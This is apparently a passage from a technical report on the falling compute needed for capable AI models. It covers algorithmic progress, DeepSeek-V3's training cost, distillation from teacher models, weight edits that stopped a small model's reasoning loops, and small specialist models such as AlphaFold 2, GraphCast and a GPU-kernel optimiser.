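OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rates in the table imply a date anywhere between mid-2024 and early 2028. Scher's data allow a more direct check. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to score at least 20 fell by 8.6x a year up to July 2025. At that rate, it falls about 150-fold in 28 months and would take two and a half years to fall 200-fold. A model that matches GPT-4 on ten benchmarks may still know much less, since Li found that memory for obscure facts hardly improves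 in models of a fixed size.

The formula gives implausible results when extrapolated this far. Reducing the compute needed to match GPT-4 from that of its original training run to 10^18 FLOP, about the size of LeWorldModel's run, would take 15 years at 3x a year and only four at 60x. Ho and colleagues warned against such extrapolation in 2024, saying they saw no compelling evidence that modern techniques would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

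### Gains that appear only in large runs

Both of Ho's papers assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find where that gain came from.

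Researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most inventions improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. The total stayed below a factor of 100 even when the researchers included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test.

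Run size explained much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 8x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size, they estimated a gain of 352x from switching to transformers, 3.7x from Chinchilla's better division of the budget, and 2.6x from everything else, or about 3,360x in all. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x, less than Moore's law alone would deliver in a decade.

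This weakens the case for small runs, but mostly for the very smallest ones. A run of 10^23 FLOP is larger than the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer, while a language model trained for an hour on one chip would not.

The extrapolation is shaky. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the trend line extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach's team also acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap.

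The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain Scher's figures either, because his data begin in 2023, when the leading models were already transformers. At 10x a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are broadly similar. The Epoch AI review takes this as a sign that much of the progress came from better training data, including text that larger models wrote.

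Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the two sources by pairing model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on the whole web and used a filter trained to predict which text would improve a model. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. Gundlach's team, relying on earlier studies, put the gain from switching between most web datasets at no more than 3x, so the size of the effect remains in dispute. If data does matter most, small developers benefit, since some of the best filtered datasets are free to download.

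Discovering new methods may still take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If so, small developers would depend on large ones for methods they have enough compute to use but not to discover.

### What did DeepSeek-V3 cost?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at two dollars an hour. Many commentators took the figure as proof that leading models no longer needed large budgets.

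V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Given the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining, each chip would have averaged about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, so the figure for the final run is believable.

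But the reported cost covers only that run and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It includes no wages and is based on rental prices for the chips, although the company needed a cluster of 2,048 of them. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, whose training is not in the total. A company starting from nothing would have had to pay for all of this, but one that copied the published methods could have skipped much of the research.

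Grok 4's $490 million figure assumes a similar hourly price, so its final run cost about 88 times as much as V3's, though Grok 4 was a later and more capable model. The comparison with GPT-4 is a better measure of progress. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later, a 2.9x reduction per year. V3 was also better on most benchmarks, so the compute needed for a given ability fell faster than that. V3's low cost continued an existing trend.

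### Open models and the "densing law"

DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. By October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months.

That lag shows how fast abilities spread, but it is weak evidence about small training runs, because an open model can also take a very large run. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is better evidence, since it was one of only a few models in Scher's data to pass 65 and took well under 10^25 FLOP.

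Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a separate measure of ability per parameter in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number it actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, a model a tenth the size can match today's best open model within a year.

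Developers can raise density by training a small model on far more text, as Meta did with Llama 3. The law therefore shows that running a model of a given ability takes less compute over time, but it doesn't show whether training one does.

### Learning from a child's share of words

A method that learned from less text would also cut training compute, unless it needed many passes over the text. Children are the usual evidence that such learning is possible. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) estimate that a young child is exposed to 10 to 100 million words, at least 10,000 times fewer than many large language models are trained on. The count excludes what the child sees and does while hearing those words.

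The BabyLM challenge gives researchers a small, fixed body of text and compares their learning methods. Feng and Frank mostly kept the method the same and varied the text, using transcripts of home recordings made from children's point of view. They trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children. Each model predicted new speech recorded around its own child better than speech recorded around the other children, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from words absent from the model's training text, which made up only 6% of the test.

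A program that only counts sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between the children's surroundings, with a correlation of 0.91. Mixing in speech from more children improved predictions but had no clear effect on grammar. With so little text, a network seems to learn mostly which words people around a child use.

The choice of text also affects which skills a small model acquires. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained 58-million-parameter models on 10 million words from either the BabyLM collection or the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In their main comparison, models trained on BabyLM's dialogue and simple prose scored 7.6 points higher on grammar, while those trained on *Britannica* scored 19.6 points higher on tracking objects as they move between boxes. The *Britannica* advantage shrank to 4.9 points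 with 37 million words of training text. A model trained on the whole web gets both kinds of text, so its developers don't have to choose between them.

The simplest of these models trained in under an hour on one chip, using about 3 × 10^16 FLOP by the usual formula. Vaira and colleagues treat them as experimental probes and do not propose them for practical use.

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero make a more ambitious claim in *Semantic Tube Prediction*. They report matching the accuracy of ordinary training with one-sixteenth of the data, and say this violates the data term of the Chinchilla law. Their method adapts to language the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of network that learns to predict a compact summary of what comes next instead of its exact pixels or words. As a language model reads a sentence, its internal state traces a path. Huang and colleagues assume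 this path should be nearly straight over short stretches, and add a penalty during training when it strays.

Under that law, training Chinchilla on a sixteenth of its data would raise its loss by about 0.19, which is more than its whole advantage over a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text. Avoiding that increase would equal two and a half years of progress at 3x a year. But the law predicts loss, and two models can be equally accurate on a set of tasks without having equal loss. Gundlach's experiments are another reason for caution, because they show that a method's value can change with the size of the training run.

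### The frontier moves too

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time, but the best models also keep improving. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, better methods alone would raise a model's score by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at constant training compute. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, partly because their developers also bought more compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would therefore improve every year but still fall about 0.25 units further behind. After four years, the gap would be about as wide as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

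According to Scher's trend line, a training run of about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP was enough in July 2025 to match GPT-4's score. xAI released Grok 4 that month, after training it with roughly 3,500 times as much compute.

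## Do small language models owe their ability to large ones?

Models that are cheap to train now match the scores of older models that were expensive to train, partly because of distillation, which trains small "student" models on the outputs of larger "teachers". How much a student's ability depends on its teacher varies with the method and task.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest method uses only the teacher's written answers, so it works even when the teacher's parameters are secret. A developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining.

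A developer who can run the teacher directly can get more out of every token. Suppose a training text reads "she put the kettle on the hob". Ordinary training treats "hob" as the only correct continuation. A teacher might give "stove" a probability of 0.6, "hob" 0.3 and "counter" 0.1, and the student can learn from all three numbers. The distillation loss for one token is:

L_KD = −Σ p_T(a) × log q_S(a)

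The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p_T is the teacher's probability for that token, and q_S is the student's. If the student gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 1.02. The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Developers can also mix this loss with the ordinary one, giving it a weight λ between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − λ) × L_ordinary + λ × L_KD

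In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) set λ to 1, so their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. They found this worked about as well as the best mixture.

Both methods train the student on text that it didn't write. When it later writes on its own, an early mistake can lead it into a situation that its training text never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempts itself. The teacher then assigns its own probability to each token of an attempt, and training lowers the average of:

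log q_S(token) − log p_T(token)

The difference is large where the student chose a token to which it gave a high probability and the teacher gave a low one. This corrects the student at the point where its attempt went wrong, while a program that checks only the final answer gives one score for the whole attempt.

Training on synthetic data is a less direct form of distillation. A large model writes textbooks, exercises or cleaned-up versions of web pages, and a developer adds them to a smaller model's training data. Microsoft relied heavily on such text to train its Phi series of small models.

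A model can also learn from a larger one by accident, because recent web pages contain a lot of text that chatbots wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, describes an experiment that guarded against this. It used a base model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, so that the training data could not include solutions written by reasoning models.

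### Does a student learn ability or only style?

After ChatGPT appeared, some developers tried to reproduce it cheaply by training open models on its answers. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues warned against this early on in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human judges rated the imitation models highly because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised, but automatic tests showed that the models were weak on facts. With more imitation data, the models' style became more like ChatGPT's, but those trained on a broad range of its answers did no better on a test of factual questions, and some did worse.

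DeepSeek's later results were much better. Its researchers trained six open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model scored 83.9% and GPT-4o scored 74.6%. A program can check the answers to such problems, so a confident style doesn't raise the score.

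The 2023 warning still seems to apply to knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The 7-billion-parameter student led GPT-4o by 18 points on MATH-500 but was slightly behind it on GPQA. GPQA questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, so these scores don't measure knowledge alone, but they agree with Li's finding that small models have little room for obscure facts. A worked solution can teach a student more than a factual answer does, because the method it shows can apply to thousands of problems.

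Better base models probably explain part of the improvement since 2023. The models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions already had considerable mathematical ability, which the training brought out.

### Could the student have learned alone?

DeepSeek's researchers also trained a model without a teacher to test whether the teacher was necessary. They used a 32-billion-parameter base model, which is too big to count as small but is the closest comparison available. One version learned from R1's samples. The other learned only by reinforcement learning, attempting problems in mathematics, coding and science for more than 10,000 training steps and learning from which attempts succeeded. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved, along with the scores of QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

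| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. Its lead was only 2.7 points on MATH-500, where both models were close to the maximum, but 25.6 points on the harder AIME problems. The researchers did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model, though they expected that would improve it further. They also judged distillation far more efficient, because reinforcement learning on this scale takes enormous computing power. The model trained without a teacher still roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, so it had learned a good deal on its own.

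Early in the project, the researchers tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

A different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, did learn through reinforcement learning. It then solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while Alibaba's instruction-trained version solved 7.9%. The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 solved 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model, so the gap overstates what the teacher contributed. These results come from one laboratory and an early version of the method. They suggest that a small model can learn some reasoning without a teacher if its pretraining has prepared it well, but that it learns much more from a good one.

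### When does a teacher save compute?

Busbridge's team, most of them at Apple, studied the same question for pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and its teacher's loss. A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

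Past a certain point, improving the teacher model made the student model worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which makes a much stronger teacher's probabilities too hard for the student to reproduce. A developer with a small student may therefore get better results from a middling teacher than from the best model available.

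If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training until the compute used to train the student passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because a model trained that way on enough text is limited only by its size, while a distilled student may also reproduce its teacher's errors. The threshold may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Google and Apple reported gains from distillation in their model families, but another team found that it produced weaker models than ordinary pretraining.

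However, if the developer must train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary training always gives the student a lower loss than distillation once the teacher's training counts towards the compute budget. If the developer distils anyway, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because running a big one over all the training text takes too much compute.

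So a teacher helps a small model reach low loss sooner, and the model can reach the same loss without one if its developer has enough compute and text. But the study measured only how well models predict ordinary English web pages. R1's samples contain long worked solutions, which web pages rarely include, and extra web text may not replace them. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence about reasoning, and the teacher made a large difference in that comparison.

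### A model that could not stop

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported what looked like a far cheaper way for a large model to help a small one. They let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, inspect and change the parameters, or weights, of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 0.8 billion of them. Astra could test its changes on 50 batches of practice problems, but it could not train the model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

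Most of the gain came from getting the model to finish reasoning. In its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to write "Wait" and reconsider the same steps again and again. The edit reduced the share of its MATH-500 answers that ran into the 32,768-token limit from 93% to 33%.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The unedited Qwen model scored 6.7% in this test. Every answer it finished was correct, so its score depended entirely on how often it finished. Claude found a different fix from Astra's, making the model's choice of the next token more random and the word "Wait" less likely. This raised the score to 58.1%, and the extra randomness alone produced a little over a quarter of the gain.

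Turning off the thinking mode was a much simpler remedy. When Syed (2026) did this in *A Bias in Disguise*, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500. That is 33 points above the starting score in the MIT experiment, where Astra's edit had added 40 points. With thinking off, Astra's edit brought no improvement, and the edited model scored 37.2%.

Syed then repaired the thinking mode without help from a larger model. The unedited model solved training problems with thinking off, and Syed used its correct solutions to train between 140 and 139,750 of its weights. This took two to nine minutes on one GPU and brought the thinking-mode score to between 39.0% and 45.5%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. With thinking off, the edited models scored the same as the unedited model, which suggests they had gained little or no new reasoning ability.

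Astra's edit may still have done more than end the loops. With the full 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1% in Syed's test, while none of Syed's edits scored above 46.7%. Combining the two edits gave 62.2%. Long reasoning probably solves some problems that a short attempt misses, once the model can finish its reasoning.

This kind of repair didn't help a second model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. It scored about 7% on MATH-500 both before and after Astra's edits, and Claude couldn't improve it either. Stopping a loop lets a model output an answer it can already work out, but doesn't give it a method it lacks.

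A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks a skill and needs more training, more parameters or a teacher model, or that it fails to deliver its answers and may need only a changed setting. Anyone testing a small model should count its unfinished answers and try it in another mode before concluding that it is too small.

The experiment also shows that it is easy to overestimate how much a small model owes to a large one. The tiny model already had most of the ability behind its apparent 40-point gain from Astra. Some of that ability may have come from an earlier teacher model, though, since Alibaba credits distillation for the performance of the small models in its previous generation, Qwen3.

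### Does the teacher's training count?

A developer who matches probabilities over a whole training text pays for up to three things: training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. With the usual approximations, the total compute is:

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are their training tokens. Running the teacher costs more than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. Take an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

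| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 9.1 × 10^24 |

The highest total is almost 13 times the lowest for the same student. Busbridge and colleagues consider several such ways of counting. They leave out the teacher's training if the teacher already exists or will also serve users, and include it if the developer must train a teacher for the purpose.

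Learning from a large model's written answers takes far less compute than matching its probabilities over trillions of tokens. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of competition problems. If its 800,000 training samples were that long, writing them took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting rejected attempts. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which R1 is based on, took over 6,000 times as much.

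The argument for leaving the teacher's training out of a small model's cost is that the teacher is trained once and can then be used to train many students. DeepSeek released six students of R1, and anyone can use R1 to train more. Training another student adds nothing to the cost of the original run, and DeepSeek would have paid much of that cost anyway because it also wanted a large model to offer to users.

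However, none of the methods DeepSeek tried would have brought R1's 32-billion-parameter student to 72.6% on the AIME problems without R1. Spreading the cost of R1's training over a thousand students would make each one's share tiny, but someone would still have to carry out the whole training run.

Whether to count the teacher model's training depends on the decision being made. A company choosing how to build its next small model should count only the cost of using an existing teacher, not the cost of training it. Anyone asking whether the field could do without large training runs should count the teacher's run in full, however many students it has, so a distilled model is not evidence that large runs are unnecessary.

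But the teacher's training run doesn't have to be very large. Pretraining V3, R1's base model, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold, yet R1's students include strong reasoning models. The student's own pretraining can take just as much compute. Alibaba is usually said to have trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, one of R1's students, that means about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before distillation, slightly more than V3's pretraining took.

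It is hard to prove that a current small model owes nothing to a larger one, since developers rarely publish their training data and the web is full of chatbot text. Busbridge's team avoided this problem by using C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, but they built their models to measure loss, not to assist users. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model is closer to a practical example. It learned to reason without a reasoning model as its teacher, although its pretraining data may have included text from larger non-reasoning models. On the AIME, it scored 13 points above GPT-4o but 33 points below the model of the same size distilled from R1. A small model for a narrow task may not need a teacher model if it can learn from the results of a search or from running its own code.

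## How little training is enough for a narrow task?

Some of the most useful AI systems of recent years are small networks trained for one scientific task without learning from a large general model. Two examples from DeepMind are AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather.

### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and those of related proteins, and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen.

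The standard test of protein structure prediction is CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind then ran the network on almost every human protein (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in those proteins.

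AlphaFold 2 is usually said to have about 93 million parameters. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of TPU v3, Google's own AI chip. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At Epoch AI's suggested utilisation rate of 0.4, the run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/7,000 of GPT-4's training compute. Jumper's team trained five final models and an earlier one that produced extra training data, so the total was about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting experiments. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) later cut the first and longer stage of training from seven days to ten hours, using up to 2,080 H100 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, that stage would cost at most about $42,000.

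GraphCast's weather forecasts compete with those made on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces its main forecast, HRES, by solving the equations of the atmosphere. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, instead trained a network on weather records from 1979 to 2017. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago at about a million points around the globe. It predicts what 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, will be at each point six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network gives a ten-day forecast after 40 steps, which together take under a minute on one chip.

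When tested on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data, GraphCast was significantly more accurate than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which the training objective weighted least. Without the two highest altitudes, the share rises to 99.7%.

Training on that objective, the average squared error, also made GraphCast's later forecasts look blurred, because a network can lower its expected error by spreading a storm over several places when the storm's path is uncertain. To check whether this explained the result, Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts to minimise their error, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the targets. But the forecast with the lowest average error may not suit a forecaster who wants to know how strong the storm will be.

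GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and took about four weeks to train on 32 TPU v4 chips, or roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the same method.

### Why such small runs were enough

Both networks have one kind of input and one kind of output. A weather network can use all its parameters on weather, whereas Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues showed that rare skills in a general language model compete for parameters with thousands of other tasks.

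Training compute also leaves out the expensive work people did to prepare the data. AlphaFold 2 learned from a public archive of experimental results, at a time when laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a set of records produced by a physics-based weather model that reconstructs past conditions from observations. So GraphCast did, in a sense, learn from another model, although that model was a simulator and not a larger neural network. GraphCast also needs a conventional forecasting system to prepare the starting conditions for each forecast, which training compute doesn't include either.

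The designers then built facts about the problem into the networks. The distances between three points must be able to form a triangle, so AlphaFold 2 updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids in groups of three. Its final stage doesn't depend on the protein's orientation, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. GraphCast passes information across a mesh of 40,962 points on the globe, with long links as well as short ones so that distant regions can affect each other within a few steps. Each layer applies the same learned function at every point, so the network can use what it learns over the Pacific when it predicts weather over the Atlantic.

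AlphaFold 2 also relies on sequences it looks up in databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion sequences. Its accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Much of the knowledge it uses is therefore outside its parameters.

### Did their successors grow?

Sutton would expect later systems to drop the built-in structure and use more data and compute, and this has partly happened in protein prediction. AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, replaced the special geometric stage with a general-purpose transformer. According to ByteDance's *SeedFold* (2025), that change increased the need for data. ByteDance therefore trained its model on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as its experimental set contained. Nearly all of the added structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2, which has more built-in knowledge.

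*SeedFold* also compares models of different widths, from 432 million to 923 million parameters. Most of the improvement came between 432 million and 533 million, even though the step from there to 923 million was much larger. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) instead shrinks an AlphaFold 3-style network by removing parts that add little accuracy. This makes predictions much faster but lowers scores for the contact surfaces between molecules by 1 to 12%.

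Weather models have grown too. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which combines four networks of about 180 million parameters each, for a total nearly 20 times GraphCast's. FGN produces a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one, and it clearly beat GenCast, DeepMind's previous model of this kind, which has 57 million parameters. FGN also uses a different method, so its size doesn't explain all of the improvement. Training each network took 490 chip-days on two newer kinds of TPU, or roughly 3 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP for the whole system, several times GraphCast's total.

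Even so, the 10^25 threshold is more than 150 times FGN's training compute. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) suggests that developers should mostly use extra compute to train for longer rather than to add parameters. Weather models may keep growing, but nothing so far suggests that a useful one needs a very large training run.

### A small language model for one programming job

Language models can specialise too. Computations on a GPU run as small programs called kernels. A compiler can make a kernel many times faster by splitting its loops into blocks, placing data in faster memory and dividing the work among the chip's threads. These choices interact, so engineers often let a search program try many combinations. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the whole list of changes in one attempt, as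 a script that the compiler then applies exactly.

The training data came from TVM MetaSchedule, a search program that proposes scripts and measures how fast the resulting kernels run. Tang's team ran it on 54,116 different computations and made 108,594 examples from the results. About 60,000 pair an unoptimised kernel with a good script, to teach the model to write a script from scratch. The other 48,000 or so also include a mediocre script, to teach it to improve an existing one. Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, wrote explanations for the scripts but did not change the scripts.

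The team then trained Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, to reproduce these answers token by token. The loss weighted the numbers that set block sizes and similar choices four times as heavily as the explanations.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight scripts for each problem, and a program tried to run them. A script that the program couldn't read earned 0, one that compiled but gave wrong results earned 0.35, and a correct one earned 1 plus a bonus for speed. The bonus depends on:

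u = log(L0 / L) / log(L0 / a)

L0 is the running time of the compiler's default kernel, L is the time of the new kernel, and a is a fast reference time. If the default takes 100 microseconds, the reference 10 and the new kernel 20, then u is 0.70. For construction, the bonus is 0.30 × u, so this script would score about 1.21. The training program rounds u down to ignore timing noise and caps it at 1.2, so the construction bonus can't exceed 0.36. Even without a bonus, a correct script scores far higher than an incorrect one.

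Tang and colleagues tested the model on 116 construction tasks and 194 refinement problems that it had not seen in training, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. "10x faster" means more than ten times faster than the default kernel, and "2x faster" means at least twice as fast as the kernel from the supplied script.

| Model | Construction: correct | Construction: correct and 10x faster | Refinement: correct | Refinement: correct and 2x faster |
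|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0 | 37.0 | 45.8 | 14.2 |
| Seed-Coder before this training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| After learning from search | 89.3 | 65.0 | 92.0 | 37.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 59.3 |

Learning from the search results made the model reliable, and reinforcement learning mostly made its kernels faster.

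The comparison with Astra and Opus favours the small model. For construction, the large models had to write complete kernels in TVM's own language, while the small model only had to write a script for the compiler to apply. For refinement, the large models had to use a format that Tang's team invented and that the small model had practised on about 100,000 examples, so some of the gap comes from familiarity with the format. The scores also count single attempts, whereas a programmer using Astra would normally let it compile its code and fix the errors.

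Format doesn't explain everything, though. Among correct first attempts, the small model's kernels had a median speed 71.8 times the default, compared with 24.0 times for Astra's and 11.2 times for Opus's. These medians aren't strictly comparable either, because each model succeeded on a different set of tasks, but the small model does seem better at this particular job. Correctness was also checked with only one randomly generated test for each computation, so some kernels counted as correct may not be.

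The small model took about 1/39 as long as the search program and usually found faster kernels in the six families of computation tested. But its training data came from 54,116 runs of the search program, which would have taken about 27,000 hours at half an hour each. A user would have to optimise more than 50,000 new kernels before the model saved that much time. Those searches may be worthwhile for a cloud company, but probably not for a team with a few dozen kernels.

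### What the base model supplied

Before this training, Seed-Coder wrote no correct kernels for the construction tasks, and only 8% of its refinement scripts were correct. But it could already read code and write structured text. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 6 trillion tokens of code and related text. One pass through that data takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-3's whole training run.

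Larger models helped prepare the data. DeepSeek-V2-Chat graded about 222,000 code files for quality, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to imitate those grades so it could filter the rest. Tang's team started from the instruction-trained version, which had also learned from examples written by other language models.

The new training took far less compute than the pretraining. Tang and colleagues don't give the length of their examples, but if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, two passes through them took about 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the pretraining. A company can therefore make a specialist model cheaply if somebody else has released a suitable base model. Nobody has tested whether a model trained from scratch on the search results alone would do as well, which would show how much of the 3 × 10^23 FLOP this task needs.

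The result applies most readily to other jobs where one program can search for good answers and another can check and score them. Few office tasks are like that. Because the comparison is between a specialist and generalists, it does not show that small models learn a speciality better than large ones. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the large models that did worse, are open, so somebody could give them the same training. Tang and colleagues did not do so because of the expense, which is a practical argument for small models.

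### The case for small models in agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools until a task is finished. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most of these calls don't need a general model. Agents tend to make the same few kinds of request, such as extracting a date or filling in the fields of a request to another program. By their estimate, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A small model trained on only one output format is also less likely to answer in another and break the surrounding software.

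A company can also build an agent with a large model and use the recorded calls to train smaller models. It first removes private information from the records and groups similar requests together. Belcak and colleagues suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to train a small model for each group. The large model still handles open-ended conversation and the hardest decisions. If the recorded answers come from the large model, this is another form of distillation.

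Belcak and colleagues respond to the common objection that large models understand language better, which helps even with narrow requests. They argue that further training can close the gap on a chosen task, and that a well-designed agent breaks complex problems into simple steps before giving them to small models. The second argument leaves the difficult part to whatever breaks the problems down. In many agents, that is another language model, and probably the one that most needs to be large.

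Upkeep is a more practical problem. A company that replaces one large model with ten specialists has to host all ten, even when some are idle, and retrain them when its tools change. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid objection and say "the jury is still out", though they expect better software to lower the cost.

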